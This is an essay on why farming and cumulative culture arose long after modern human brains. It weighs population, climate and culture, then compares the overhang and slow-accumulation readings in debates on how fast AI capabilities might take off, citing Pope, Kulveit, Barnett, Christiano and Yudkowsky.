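One candidate for the missing condition is a large enough population. Suppose people learn a difficult skill by copying someone good at it. Most end up a little worse than the person they copied, and a few end up better. A large group has more of these rare successes, so its skills can hold steady or improve, while in a small group they tend to decay. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich put this idea into an equation for a single population, and *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) extended it to many groups that exchange migrants.

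In computer simulations by Powell and colleagues, groups with high and low levels of skill could exist side by side for long periods, according to a summary by the blogger Dienekes (2009). The level each group maintained depended on local population density or on how much people moved between groups. Art, ornaments and more complex tools became established in western Eurasia about 45,000 years ago, but many of them had already appeared for a time in southern Africa some 45,000 years earlier. Powell and colleagues used genetic data to estimate past population sizes, and found that sub-Saharan Africa, Europe and the Middle East had similar population densities when these behaviours appeared in each region. There was also evidence that a worsening climate had reduced the African population at about the time the behaviours disappeared there. If this account is right, they could have developed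 without any change in the brain.

Critics have objected that the result depends on an unrealistic assumption that people can find and learn from the most skilled person around. In many foraging societies, children learn a great deal from their parents and other close relatives, and if simulated people learn that way, a larger population helps much less. The critics also point out that among the hunter-gatherers anthropologists have studied, larger populations do not reliably have more complex tools.

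The first criticism may go too far. *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) cites research showing that a typical forager sees hundreds of other people make tools in a lifetime. Young children learn mainly from their mothers, but from about age four they spend most of the day in mixed-age groups, where they learn from one another.

Recent genetic evidence raises a different difficulty for explanations based on population size. Jakobsson and colleagues estimate that the southern African population was largest about 200,000 years ago, with an effective size of around 30,000, and began to decline between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. (Effective size is the number of breeding individuals that would produce the observed genetic diversity, and is usually well below the number of people alive.) The region's best-known burst of innovation, which included shell beads, carved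 bone and finely worked spearheads, lasted from about 75,000 to 70,000 years ago. If innovation depended on population size, this burst should have come much earlier. However, effective size is only a rough guide to density and can be misleadingly high when a population consists of separate groups.

Sterelny and Hiscock think that connections between groups mattered more than population size. Chimpanzee groups are closed and mostly hostile to one another, so crowding them together would only produce more conflict. Human foragers visit, marry and trade across groups, so a group that loses a skill can relearn it from its neighbours. But these connections depend on kinship rules, shared rituals, gifts and often a common language, all of which people had to develop first. A large, well-connected population is therefore partly a product of culture, not an external cause like a change in climate.

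Population also does little to explain farming. Powell and colleagues estimate that Europe and the Middle East had reached the relevant density more than 30,000 years before anyone farmed. The large increase in population came after farming began.

### Climate

Climate is the most plausible outside condition, and several anthropologists have argued that it made farming impossible throughout the last ice age. The air was dry and held less carbon dioxide, which slows plant growth. Carbon dioxide was about 190 parts per million at the coldest stage, compared with about 260 when the Holocene began. The climate was also extremely unstable. Greenland ice cores record warmings of around 10 degrees Celsius within a few decades. Turning a wild grass into a dependable crop takes many generations of sowing and selection, and a community could hardly have kept this up while its rainfall and growing season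 changed so much.

The same anthropologists think that farming became hard to avoid once the climate settled. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to outnumber and displace their neighbours. A lack of knowledge about plants probably didn't hold farming back, since people at Ohalo, a camp on the shore of the Sea of Galilee, were already gathering wild wheat and barley about 23,000 years ago.

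Farming began independently in several regions, all during the Holocene, and this timing is the best evidence that something outside human societies had held it back. Farming started in Western Asia about 11,000 years ago, in northern and southern China within the next few thousand years, and in New Guinea by about 7,000 years ago. People in Mexico were growing squash about 10,000 years ago and maize about 9,000 years ago. In eastern North America, people domesticated several local seed plants around 5,000 years ago. Most of these communities were too far apart to have learned from one another.

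A rough calculation shows how unlikely that would be as a coincidence. People have lived in all four Asian and Pacific regions for about 45,000 years, and the Holocene makes up 26 percent of that time. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any point, the chance of it beginning in the Holocene in all four regions would be 0.26⁴, or about 1 in 220. If the two Chinese origins influenced each other and count as one, the chance is about 1 in 57. The calculation excludes the American cases because people reached the Americas late in the Pleistocene and had little time to start farming before it ended.

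Besides climate and chance, a shared starting point could explain why farming began at similar times. The people in these regions all descended from the same migration out of Africa and took similar skills with them, so knowledge may have built up at about the same speed everywhere and reached the level that farming required at about the same time. But Western Asia and New Guinea began farming within about 4,000 years of each other after some 50,000 years of largely separate history, so their rates of progress would have had to match to within about 8 percent. The archaeological record gives little reason to expect this. Sterelny and Hiscock describe long-lasting regional traditions that developed quite differently. In northern Australia, for instance, people made stone axes with ground edges and handles, while people further south did not, although no obvious barrier separated the two areas.

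A common outside cause therefore explains the timing better, and low carbon dioxide is a particularly good candidate because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and affected plants everywhere. The most violent temperature swings were in the far north, so they explain little about New Guinea.

Even so, a good climate did not make people farm. People in Australia kept hunting and gathering throughout the Holocene, and where farming did arise independently, its starting dates are spread over about 6,000 years. Better conditions seem to have removed an obstacle, but the delay before farming began still varied by region.

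### Culture

The last possibility is that people were missing part of culture itself. The philosopher Kim Sterelny and the archaeologist Peter Hiscock argue that cumulative culture arose step by step from many social and mental factors, none of which was decisive. They reject the popular view that it required a special mental adaptation for exact imitation, because much of what foragers know cannot be learned by copying movements. Tracking an animal involves no fixed sequence of actions, and a toolmaker has to adjust every blow to the stone in hand. Learners have to combine what they see, what others tell them and what they discover by trying. That ability improved gradually over human evolution, and Sterelny and Hiscock see no point at which it suddenly became sufficient.

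Several techniques typical of the Middle Stone Age, including fitting stone points to handles, appear earlier, but rarely. Sterelny and Hiscock offer an economic explanation. At first, a new tool takes a lot of work to make, and only a few people can make it. Adults will not let children play with something so valuable, so the next generation gets little practice. If the few experts move away or die, the group loses the skill. Once many people have mastered a technique, it takes less work, is easier to learn and is much less likely to be lost.

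Techniques also make other techniques possible. A community that can make string can go on to make nets, snares, fitted clothes, rafts and bows. People who develop a glue for one tool can use it on the next. But some steps are difficult because a half-finished version has no value. A weak or inaccurate bow is worse than a good spear-thrower, so people have to experiment and practise for a long time before a bow helps them hunt. Only a community that has already built up a surplus of food and time can do that.

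Childhood is part of the account too. Foraging children have years to play and explore with little supervision, and by their early teens they have learned all but the hardest skills. This works only if adults find enough food for them and predators have learned to stay away from camp. Better skills provided both, which allowed longer learning and so improved skills further. Sterelny and Hiscock add that culture changes how people think as well as what they know, as learning to read does. So part of what looks like inborn capacity in a modern adult is the result of upbringing.

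By the late Pleistocene, foragers lived much like those anthropologists have studied. They had bows, fitted clothes, wide exchange networks and probably rituals. The main exception was large collective projects, such as big fish traps or long fences for driving game. The evidence for these so far dates only from the Holocene.

Sterelny and Hiscock show that social and economic conditions could explain the record without any change in the brain, but they accept that such changes may well have contributed. Their account stops before farming. For the period it covers, it undermines the idea that the brain was finished and people were just waiting for the world to change. People mostly lacked techniques, connections and ways of raising children, and they were slowly developing all of these themselves.

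### An earlier warm period

The climate has been about as favourable as it is now once before in the lifetime of our species. From about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, the world was at least as warm as in the Holocene, with a similar level of carbon dioxide. People with modern-sized brains were living in Africa and, by about 120,000 years ago, in what is now Israel, but as far as anyone knows, none of them farmed.

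This makes it hard to hold both premises in their simplest form. If people already had the capacity to farm 130,000 years ago, a bad climate cannot have been the only thing holding them back. Traces of a brief experiment with crops might have disappeared since, but something as successful as Holocene farming would probably have left some sign.

The easiest explanation is that farming depended partly on culture. People in the earlier warm period probably had good enough brains, but they had far fewer tools, social ties and skills with plants than foragers had by the end of the ice age. The first premise then holds in its weaker sense, and the second is true of only part of the lag. An unsuitable climate probably held back farming during the last ice age, but for much of the time before that, people would not have been ready even in good conditions. When the Holocene came, people had long had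 the brains for farming, but their stock of skills was much more recent. If there was an overhang, it had been building up for tens of thousands of years, not the full 290,000.

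## What is the case for reading the lag as an overhang?

People had brains good enough for farming tens of thousands of years before they farmed, but the brain is only one candidate for the resource that went unused. Writers who compare human evolution with AI have proposed others: the ability to learn alone, which became far more useful once people copied one another; the lessons that were lost when each generation died; and, for AI only, the knowledge that people have since recorded. Evolution probably did leave a lot of learning ability unused until culture put it to use, but that seems to have happened long before farming, which makes it harder to read the lag as an overhang.

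### Learning alone before learning from others

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated how brains evolve in animals that rely on knowledge to survive. Fifty groups of ten individuals evolve for 200,000 generations, which would be five or six million years for humans. Each individual inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or by copying others. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, and knowledge improves the chance of surviving. But a larger brain also increases the risk of death, in proportion to the square of its size. An animal with no knowledge has a 1 percent risk of dying before it can reproduce if its brain is size 10, 25 percent at size 50, and 100 percent at size 100.

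Copying is useless when nobody knows anything worth copying. When Muthukrishna and colleagues started some simulation runs with a population of copiers, solitary learners quickly took over, and copying became useful again only after they had produced enough knowledge. Growth could then reinforce itself, because more knowledge supported larger groups and larger groups offered more to copy. The benefits of bigger brains and longer childhoods came to outweigh their drawbacks. In a few runs, groups came to know so much that an individual with an average brain would have had less than a 0.1 percent chance of working it out alone. The researchers count such knowledge as cumulative culture.

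It appeared only under narrow conditions. Copying had to be almost perfect in runs that began with solitary learners, while copies had to keep only a little over 85 percent of the original in runs that began with copiers. The environment also had to be rich enough for the benefits of knowledge to outweigh the drawbacks of a large brain. Finally, the most knowledgeable individuals could have only slightly more children than the rest, because otherwise big-brained solitary learners crowded out the copiers and often died out themselves.

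In 2019 a LessWrong contributor applied the simulation to AI, arguing that researchers are still working on how well a system learns by itself. Once that ability passes some threshold, the contributor argued, learning from other systems will also become worthwhile, and intelligence will rise very fast. Individual learning is the stock, and effective social learning is the missing input. The simulation also offers an answer to Paul Christiano's objection that evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities that later made humans so successful. In the simulation, selection rewards useful knowledge throughout.

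The contributor left open whether social learning is a separate ability that developers would have to build or one that grows out of general abilities such as attention and working memory. If it grows out of general abilities, it could appear without anyone adding it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this account of human evolution reasonably convincing but doubted that it applied to AI. Shah replied that humans need to copy one another because the resources a brain needs grow faster than its size and because people die. An AI does not have to age, and Shah expected the resources it needs to grow only in proportion to its size. Suppose a group needs N pieces of knowledge and a learner of size 1 can discover one piece using K units of resources. The table gives the calculation for N = 100.

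| How the cost of a learner grows | One learner discovers all 100 pieces | 100 learners discover one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of its size, as in the simulation | 10,000K | 100K, plus the cost of copying |
| In proportion to its size, as Shah assumes for AI | 100K | 100K, plus the cost of copying |

Dividing the work among brains like those in the simulation cuts the resources needed for discovery by a factor of a hundred, leaving plenty for copying. With AI, dividing the work saves nothing, and copying uses additional resources. The 2019 contributor answered that social learning would matter more if computing power were scarce. Shah pointed out that scarcity raises K in every cell of the table, so it doesn't change which arrangement needs fewer resources.

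Shah's calculation leaves out storage. Nobody in the simulation can know more than their brain can hold, so a hundred small brains could not each absorb all hundred pieces. AI costs are not quite proportional to size either. Under the scaling rules that many developers adopted in 2022, a larger model also needs more training data, so doubling its size roughly quadruples the cost of training it. But a developer pays that cost once and can then copy the finished model, whereas every human starts learning from birth. So Shah's main point, that the limits that made social learning so valuable to humans are weaker or absent in AI, still holds. Shah expects AI to learn from people in practice, because that gives it access to what they already know, but argues that this can only bring it up to human level.

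The simulation also poses a problem for the overhang reading, because better solitary learning does not always make copying more likely to start. When individuals learn very well alone, they gain little from copying, and it is hard for copying to get started unless it is extremely accurate. In most runs, individuals still learned mainly alone at the end.

Real animals can apparently stay in that condition too. An octopus, for example, may be clever without being anywhere near a cultural takeoff. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Relative to body size, these animals have some of the largest brains among invertebrates, yet most live short, largely solitary lives, and many are cannibals. Species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor tended to have larger brains,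 but more sociable species did not. Although Basava and colleagues do not claim that habitat caused the difference, the result fits the simulation's prediction that large brains can evolve through solitary learning alone.

The simulation also covers the wrong period. It models the millions of years in which the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size, and that growth was over by the time of the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils. If social learning released an overhang of individual learning, it did so before or during that growth, and therefore before the nearly 300,000 years that people then spent hunting and gathering.

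### Learning that died with the learner

An animal learns throughout its life, and nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimated how much faster progress could become once a species kept even a little of it. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers a conservative figure, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds:

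2 updates per second × 630 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection updates the genes only once in that time. If people pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates while the genes gain one. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times faster and suspects the true advantage is larger, because each update in a brain probably does more than one round of selection.

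The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion can hold even if they are far off. Genes would keep pace only if people passed on less than about one part in a billion of what they learn. A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats every update as if it could add something new. Much of what a child learns, such as how to walk or recognise a face, is also learned by every other child, so passing it on would add nothing to shared knowledge.

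On this account, humans had a huge overhang. The stock was the learning that brains did within a lifetime, and the missing input was a way to pass enough of it on. But Pope describes this overhang to argue that AI has nothing like it. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to run a learner for about a billion steps, make one small adjustment to its design, delete everything it had learned and start again. Developers instead spend most of their computing power on training a single large model. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner process than on the outer one, but other researchers then got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

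Developers do train each new model from scratch, which looks like a similar waste. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so there is comparatively little old work to recover. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. If each used twice as much, recovering all the earlier work would at most double the total. Both gains are far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

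The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Suppose that minds in general tend to make sudden leaps in ability. The human leap would then be no surprise. But if Pope is right about evolution's bottleneck, the leap would have happened even without any such tendency:

P(human leap | general tendency) ÷ P(human leap | no general tendency) ≈ 1

Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for example if AIs do AI research or seek out their own training data. But any reason to expect one would have to come from evidence about AI, and Pope expects such a takeoff to be less abrupt than the human one.

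Jan Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the history behind this argument. Animals have many ways besides genes to pass things on to their young. Parents teach them, mothers give them useful microbes, and beavers leave them dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. These make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the cortex. Kulveit takes this to mean that monkeys have a high-capacity channel for learning from their parents, and he finds it suspicious that they would leave an enormous advantage unused.

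Pope answers that these channels are already full. A young chimpanzee that learns from its mother how to crack nuts is better off than one that has to find out alone. But its own young will get the same head start and nothing more, so the advantage doesn't grow from one generation to the next. Human culture keeps growing, so how fast people learn within a lifetime can affect the rate of progress across generations.

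Kulveit agrees that humans pass on much more than other animals but doubts that those animals are already passing on all they can. They may have spare capacity that they don't use because passing on more would be a net disadvantage. If so, something other than greater capacity must have made it worthwhile for humans to pass on more. Kulveit suggests it was culture itself, as a second kind of evolution in which many brains search together and ideas outlive the people who had them. That search could find things as different as fire, symbolic communication and trade.

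We also can't identify the original cause by looking at what is unusual about people now. Genes have evolved alongside culture for about ten thousand generations, so people may be good at absorbing knowledge because culture selected for it. Kulveit compares this to dog breeding, which explains why chihuahuas differ so much from wolves without assuming that their ancestors had an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness.

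Kulveit then imagines a fantasy world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes human ancestors 50 percent fitter. Any creature able to imitate could pass the spell on, since it holds only about as much information as sixteen typed characters. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and getting 127 bits right does nothing. Our ancestors could therefore have had plenty of capacity to transmit information and still have waited a very long time to find the string. Like the aeroplane's range before 1919, the string is a barrier that makes partial progress useless, so finding it would bring a sudden jump.

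The nearest real equivalent of the string may be symbolic language. Kulveit compares its arrival to connecting a modem to an old telephone line, which then carries far more over the same wire than it did with voice calls. There is no direct evidence that human culture began with such a jump, and the gradual growth of skills that Sterelny and Hiscock describe is some evidence against it. But Kulveit only needs the jump to be possible, because Pope's case for ignoring evolution when forecasting AI depends on knowing the mechanism. Kulveit's criticism of that case is convincing on this point.

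Kulveit also doubts that AI training is as efficient as Pope thinks. Once a conversation ends, GPT-4, like GPT-3, keeps nothing the user explained to it, so each conversation resembles an animal's life in Pope's account. How much AI could gain from keeping what it learns in conversations depends partly on whether models can teach themselves anything new, an ability Steven Byrnes calls autonomous learning. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* suggests comparing such cases by their "slack", the room a learning process has before the process that set it up corrects it. It proposes measuring slack in AI by, for instance, counting the unsupervised steps between rewarded actions.

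Even if Pope is right about why culture outran genes, that doesn't explain why people who already had culture took so long to start farming. If culture works 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, a thousand years of it should accomplish as much as 100 million years of natural selection. The people who pierced shells and engraved ochre at Blombos Cave some 70,000 years ago were clearly passing on skills, but nobody farmed for another 60,000 years.

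A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* counted two sharp left turns. In the first, humans with modern behaviour became vastly more capable than other human species. In the second, which began with farming, complex societies became vastly more capable than other groups of humans. The commenter wrote that Pope had offered an explanation of the first turn, but asked why there should be another jump once enough modern humans live together. The commenter suspected that the answer lies in human intelligence generally, and that similar jumps in AI are therefore worth worrying about.

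Pope's mechanism may well describe the last few thousand years if we extend it by supposing that people passed on a larger fraction of what they knew at each stage, first through language, then writing, then printing. But this extension can't explain farming, which began more than 5,000 years before writing.

Another commenter, replying to Kulveit, also thought farming was the better candidate for the turn, and guessed that the human brain kept reorganising for about 250,000 years after reaching full size. If so, early *Homo sapiens* would have seemed seriously impaired by today's standards, even with a modern education. The early split between the Khoe-San and other populations makes such a long reorganisation unlikely. For most of the lag, then, both the brains and the means of passing on knowledge seem to have been in place, so if anything was still building up unused, it was something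 other than Pope's stock.

### Knowledge that waits for a learner

The argument from a culture overhang avoids this problem, because what waits is recorded knowledge and not a brain.

Children show how quickly a learner can absorb such a stock. By the age of seven or so, a child can write numbers with a zero. People in Mesopotamia were writing numbers before 3000 BC, but almost 4,000 years passed before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta set out rules for calculating with zero, in 628. By eighteen, many students have also learned some calculus and know that germs cause disease. They didn't need better brains than Brahmagupta's, because an industrial society has worked out more for them to learn and has schools to teach it.

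Catching up is fast mainly because copying an answer takes much less work than finding one. Kulveit's string is an extreme example. Someone guessing at random would need more than 10³⁸ tries on average to find it, but could learn it from a neighbour in a minute. Copying also spares the learner the dead ends, and a good teacher puts the steps in a sensible order. Liimatainen adds that culture has adapted to its learners, since ideas last when people find them easy to learn, pass on and combine. An AI that learns in roughly the way people do should benefit from this too.

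Whole countries can catch up too. In 1960, output per person in South Korea was about a tenth of the American level. By 2000 it was about half. Over those forty years, South Korean output per person rose more than tenfold after inflation, while American output per person more than doubled. A rise similar to South Korea's had taken the United States about a century and a half, ending in the late 1960s. South Korean firms could buy machines, license designs and hire foreign engineers. Hyundai's first car of its own, the Pony of 1975, had a Mitsubishi engine and an Italian-designed body.

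A simple formula describes how this kind of growth slows down:

follower's growth rate = leader's growth rate + c × ln(leader's level ÷ follower's level)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and c is the speed of catching up. For South Korea to rise from a tenth to half of the leader's level in forty years, c has to be about 0.03. Catching up would then add about 7 percentage points to South Korea's growth in 1960, only 2 points in 2000, and nothing if the country drew level. In practice, South Korean growth per person had fallen below 3 percent a year by the 2010s. Catching up is therefore a change in level, even though it looks like a change in growth rate while it lasts. A country at the frontier has nobody left to copy, so further progress has to come from discovery, which is slower.

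The formula wrongly predicts the fastest growth in 1960, when the gap was widest. South Korea grew more slowly in the early 1960s than in the following two decades, because more people first had to go to school and firms had to learn how to use what they bought. Many countries never reached that faster growth. Ghana's output per person was about as high as South Korea's in 1960, and it could draw on the same foreign knowledge, but it was hardly any richer in 2000. A large stock of knowledge doesn't guarantee rapid progress, and a learner may need to know a good deal already to make much use of it.

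Nobody in the Pleistocene could have caught up like this, because no society was ahead. The case for a sudden takeoff from a culture overhang therefore depends on what happens when an AI becomes a better learner.

Lukas Gloor's case for an abrupt improvement starts by distinguishing the potential to learn from the competence someone has after years of learning. Small differences in potential compound into larger differences in competence. Two children may score 95 and 100 percent on the same school test, but if one is slightly more curious and has slightly better judgement, that child will read more, choose better books and get more out of them. By the end of university, the two may be far apart in competence.

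Gloor then imagines copying a twelve-year-old's mind many times and giving the copies a thousand years, without ageing, to read the whole internet and produce something useful. They would probably fail. Copies of the same person at nineteen might succeed spectacularly, because they could make flexible plans, tell good ideas from bad ones and divide the work sensibly. Gloor expects AI to cross a similar threshold. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human knowledge but did little with it. Reading a book about biased thinking, for example, did not lead it to look for its own biases. A model that did such things could suddenly get far more out of everything it had read.

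This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would have read most of the internet while it was becoming capable, since it may have understood little of what it read. But the thought experiment compares a twelve-year-old with a nineteen-year-old and skips the years in between, and developers release many models over the equivalent of those years. If each model gets somewhat more out of the same text than the last, much of the gain will have been made before any model reaches Gloor's threshold. Some of it may already be arriving gradually, since developers can use existing models to select good training text for new ones. A sudden jump would require one model to get little from the text and the next, only slightly more capable, to get nearly everything.

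It is also uncertain how much AI would slow down after catching up. Another commenter on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* expects it to slow considerably. The commenter thinks that most people never discover anything new, that humanity advances because everyone else copies the few who do, and that useful new behaviour is just as rare among all the things an AI could try. Someone replying to Liimatainen disagrees, arguing that an algorithm able to get more out of human knowledge than people can should also be better at going beyond it.

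Whether the slowdown at the frontier happens depends largely on how easy it is to check a new idea. A chess program can play against itself and get a clear result from every game, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In such fields an AI can generate attempts, keep the ones that pass and train on them, so it can keep learning beyond what humans know. Nobody has an equally quick test for which of two military strategies or engineering designs is better. There an AI may have to wait for experiments, as people do, and the slowdown is much more likely.

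## What is the case for reading the lag as slow accumulation?

The accumulation reading explains the lag without an overhang. Early people had not yet built up and handed down enough knowledge for farming or writing, and they had nobody ahead of them to copy. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case that human power comes from this inherited knowledge. Some writers on AI conclude from his case that a clever new machine would add to human progress without suddenly outpacing it.

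### Know-how that nobody could work out alone

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich argues against the view that humans succeeded through raw intelligence. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about the book, retells his stories of European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country. They were strong young men, often chosen for their education, and most had some experience living outdoors. But they usually starved, in some cases on land the Inuit considered among their richest hunting grounds.

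Hunting a seal through the ice shows what they lacked. An Inuit hunter looks for a breathing hole where snow covers the ice, because on bare ice the seal would hear someone coming. The hunter smells the hole to check that seals still use it, feels its shape with a curved piece of caribou antler, and covers it with snow except for a small gap topped with down. When the down moves, the hunter drives in a harpoon with a detachable head on a line of braided sinew. The spike at the other end, used to kill the seal, is made of polar bear bone, so someone also has to know how to kill a bear. Cooking the meat takes a soapstone lamp that burns blubber, because no trees grow there. People get drinking water from old sea ice, which has lost most of its salt and which they recognise by its colour and texture.

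Many of these steps are useless without the others, so a clever newcomer can't solve the problem piece by piece before the food runs out. But the explorers had months, or a few years at most, so their deaths show only that a small party can't reinvent a way of life that quickly. We can't tell from them how long a settled group would need, and the ancestors of the Inuit could feed themselves in other ways while they learned.

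Maize is a better example of something no individual could have worked out, because the cook never sees the main benefit of preparing it properly. People in ancient Mexico soaked their maize in water with burnt, ground-up seashells. This releases niacin, a vitamin the body otherwise gets very little of from the grain. Someone who skips the soaking falls ill only after months of eating little besides maize. Europeans adopted maize without the soaking. By official figures, some three million Americans developed vitamin deficiencies from eating it untreated, and up to 100,000 of them died. Scientists did not identify the missing vitamin until 1937.

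Mexican cooks may have begun soaking maize because it loosens the hulls and makes a dough that holds together. Their children copied the habit and got the vitamin as well. Henrich thinks people copy successful individuals broadly because they can't tell which habits matter. Someone who admires a basketball star may copy both the star's training and the star's habit of eating carrots, without knowing which one helped. This kind of copying preserves useful steps that nobody understands, along with many useless ones.

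How much a society knows then depends on how well people pass things on. If they passed on everything, the stock of knowledge could only grow. If they lose some of it in each generation, *Book Review* explains, gains and losses eventually balance. With a fixed rate of loss, the balance point is easy to calculate:

stock at which growth stops = techniques invented per generation ÷ share lost per generation

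If a group invents two techniques per generation and loses 10 percent of those it has, it levels off at 20 techniques. If it loses only 5 percent, it levels off at 40. Under these conditions, the lag would have been mostly long plateaus, with little steady growth. That fits the African record, in which skills appeared and then disappeared. Anything that reduced the losses, such as closer contact between groups, would start a new rise and look much like a release condition. But people would still have had to invent the additional techniques, so no finished ability would have existed beforehand.

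### An AI that joins the existing economy

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, used Henrich's account to argue against a sudden takeoff. He argued that a capable brain can't be enough for a civilisation, because otherwise dolphins might have one, and that people also needed language and the ability to build up knowledge over generations. He had the impression that civilisation arose at the end of the Pleistocene and that its rise didn't coincide with an improvement in the brain. He wondered whether *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, might have built a simpler civilisation if it had not lived through repeated ice ages.

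The timing is about right for farming, but it fits the overhang reading equally well. The suggestion about *Homo erectus* is weak because the species survived for well over a million years, including many warm periods between ice ages, and left no trace of farms or villages.

Barnett's main argument is that cumulative culture began with a "zero-to-one discontinuity". Animals can go for a very long time without accumulating any culture, but once one species accumulates a little, its power soon grows enormously. A learner that accumulates culture slightly faster than people do would not cause a comparable jump, because people are already accumulating it.

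An AI that built up knowledge 10 percent faster than humanity has would still need about 270,000 years, working alone and from nothing, to repeat what took humans 300,000. It would do far better to use what people already know and sell its work to them. Barnett therefore expects such an AI to become one input to the human economy, like a brilliant professor or a worker who is easy to copy. It could greatly speed up technology without founding a separate civilisation in the way that humans did when they left other animals behind.

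This argument depends on the AI being only slightly better than humans. If it accumulated knowledge a thousand times faster than humanity, it would need 300 years instead, or less if it started from human knowledge. Several people have objected that the limits on human accumulation are mostly biological, so a machine might well be that much faster.

In 2019, Barnett gave a reason to expect small steps. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could already absorb human culture to some extent, and he saw no sharp line between absorbing it inefficiently and absorbing it well. On this view, AI had already made its own move from zero to one. A critic replied that GPT-2 picked up only superficial knowledge, and that a new algorithm might take AI from there to deep understanding in one leap. Even if the scale is continuous, developers may not move along it gradually.

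It is also unclear how much starting from zero matters by itself, since any first example, like the first clay tablet, counts as an infinite jump. AI Impacts considers the related idea that a new technology might also start high on some other measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had built a series of narrower ones first, but wingspan matters little to society. AI Impacts argues that if a new trait were important, a broader measure that people already cared about would jump too.

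Cumulative culture seems to have started at a low level by this test. On broader measures, neither the number of people nor the complexity of their tools is known to have leapt when culture began to accumulate, which fits Sterelny and Hiscock's gradual account. Barnett is right that the rise of humans was fast by evolutionary standards, since 300,000 years is only about 4 percent of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But it was slow relative to a human life, since hundreds of generations could pass with little change.

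### The jump from chimpanzees to humans

Even if culture grew slowly at first, humans ended up far more powerful than their closest relatives after a short period of separate evolution. AI Impacts examines this as a possible argument for a sudden takeoff. Evolution seems to have abruptly increased what intelligence could achieve somewhere near the human level, so AI research might do the same.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. Yet a chimpanzee is still recognisably another clever animal, while humans have built spaceships. The post then converts evolutionary time into AI time. If animal intelligence took 500 million years to develop and AI research began in 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about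 one year of research. The post rightly calls this comparison forced, since the result depends on the periods chosen. Someone in Barnett's discussion counted from the origin of life to *Homo erectus* instead and got less than two weeks.

Paul Christiano answered the argument in 2018. In his view, evolution selected chimpanzees for whatever helped them survive and reproduce, which overlapped only partly with the abilities needed to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but there was little selection for them. Christiano argues that a process can steadily improve what it selects for while other abilities change abruptly. People building AI will select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow much more smoothly.

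*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales rise from almost nothing to millions. The products were an overhang, and only a company that cared little about profit would have let it build up. Christiano can therefore allow for an overhang in the evolution of human ancestors while arguing that competitive AI companies would not leave a similar one unused for long. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

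AI Impacts makes the same point about selection. It argues that if someone had bred animals for human-like success, they should have been able to produce chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. AI developers would then build such intermediate systems before human-level ones.

Yudkowsky replies that humans are evidence about minds in general, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting other people could also build nuclear plants, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to open up a huge range of tasks at once. Yudkowsky accepts that AI may follow a different path because developers are deliberately seeking general ability, but that doesn't show the path will be smooth.

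This reply is partly right. Christiano explains why the jump from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence of a coming jump in AI, but positive evidence of smooth progress has to come from the record of other technologies. Yudkowsky treats the wide range of human abilities as a property of the brain. If Henrich is right, much of that range comes from knowledge that people added later. Nobody built a nuclear plant until thousands of generations had contributed to that knowledge.

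### Ngo's doubts about the selection argument

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo asks why chimpanzees have so little culture when they have good general mental skills and good social ones. Ngo considers three explanations and gives each a rough probability of being the most important:

- Culture is of little use until a species is nearly human in other respects (40 percent).
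- Culture would have helped other species, but evolution failed to select for it (45 percent).
- Advanced cultural skills are too complex for a species whose general and social skills are below the human level (15 percent).

Christiano's argument fits best with a failure of selection. Such a failure is plausible because of the chicken-and-egg problem Byrnes describes, and because listeners have to worry about lies. But animals have overcome similar problems in evolving to help one another, often by starting with close relatives. Ngo notes that language may have started that way too.

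If culture becomes useful only near the human level, a sudden increase is to be expected even from a process that selects for culture all along. More accurate copying could produce such an increase. When each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95 percent, it comes at the twentieth. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this example to show how a modest improvement in learning could make culture accumulate much faster. One commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty. A species might be able to pass on fishing long before house-building, so the number of skills it kept would grow more gradually than the durability of any one skill.

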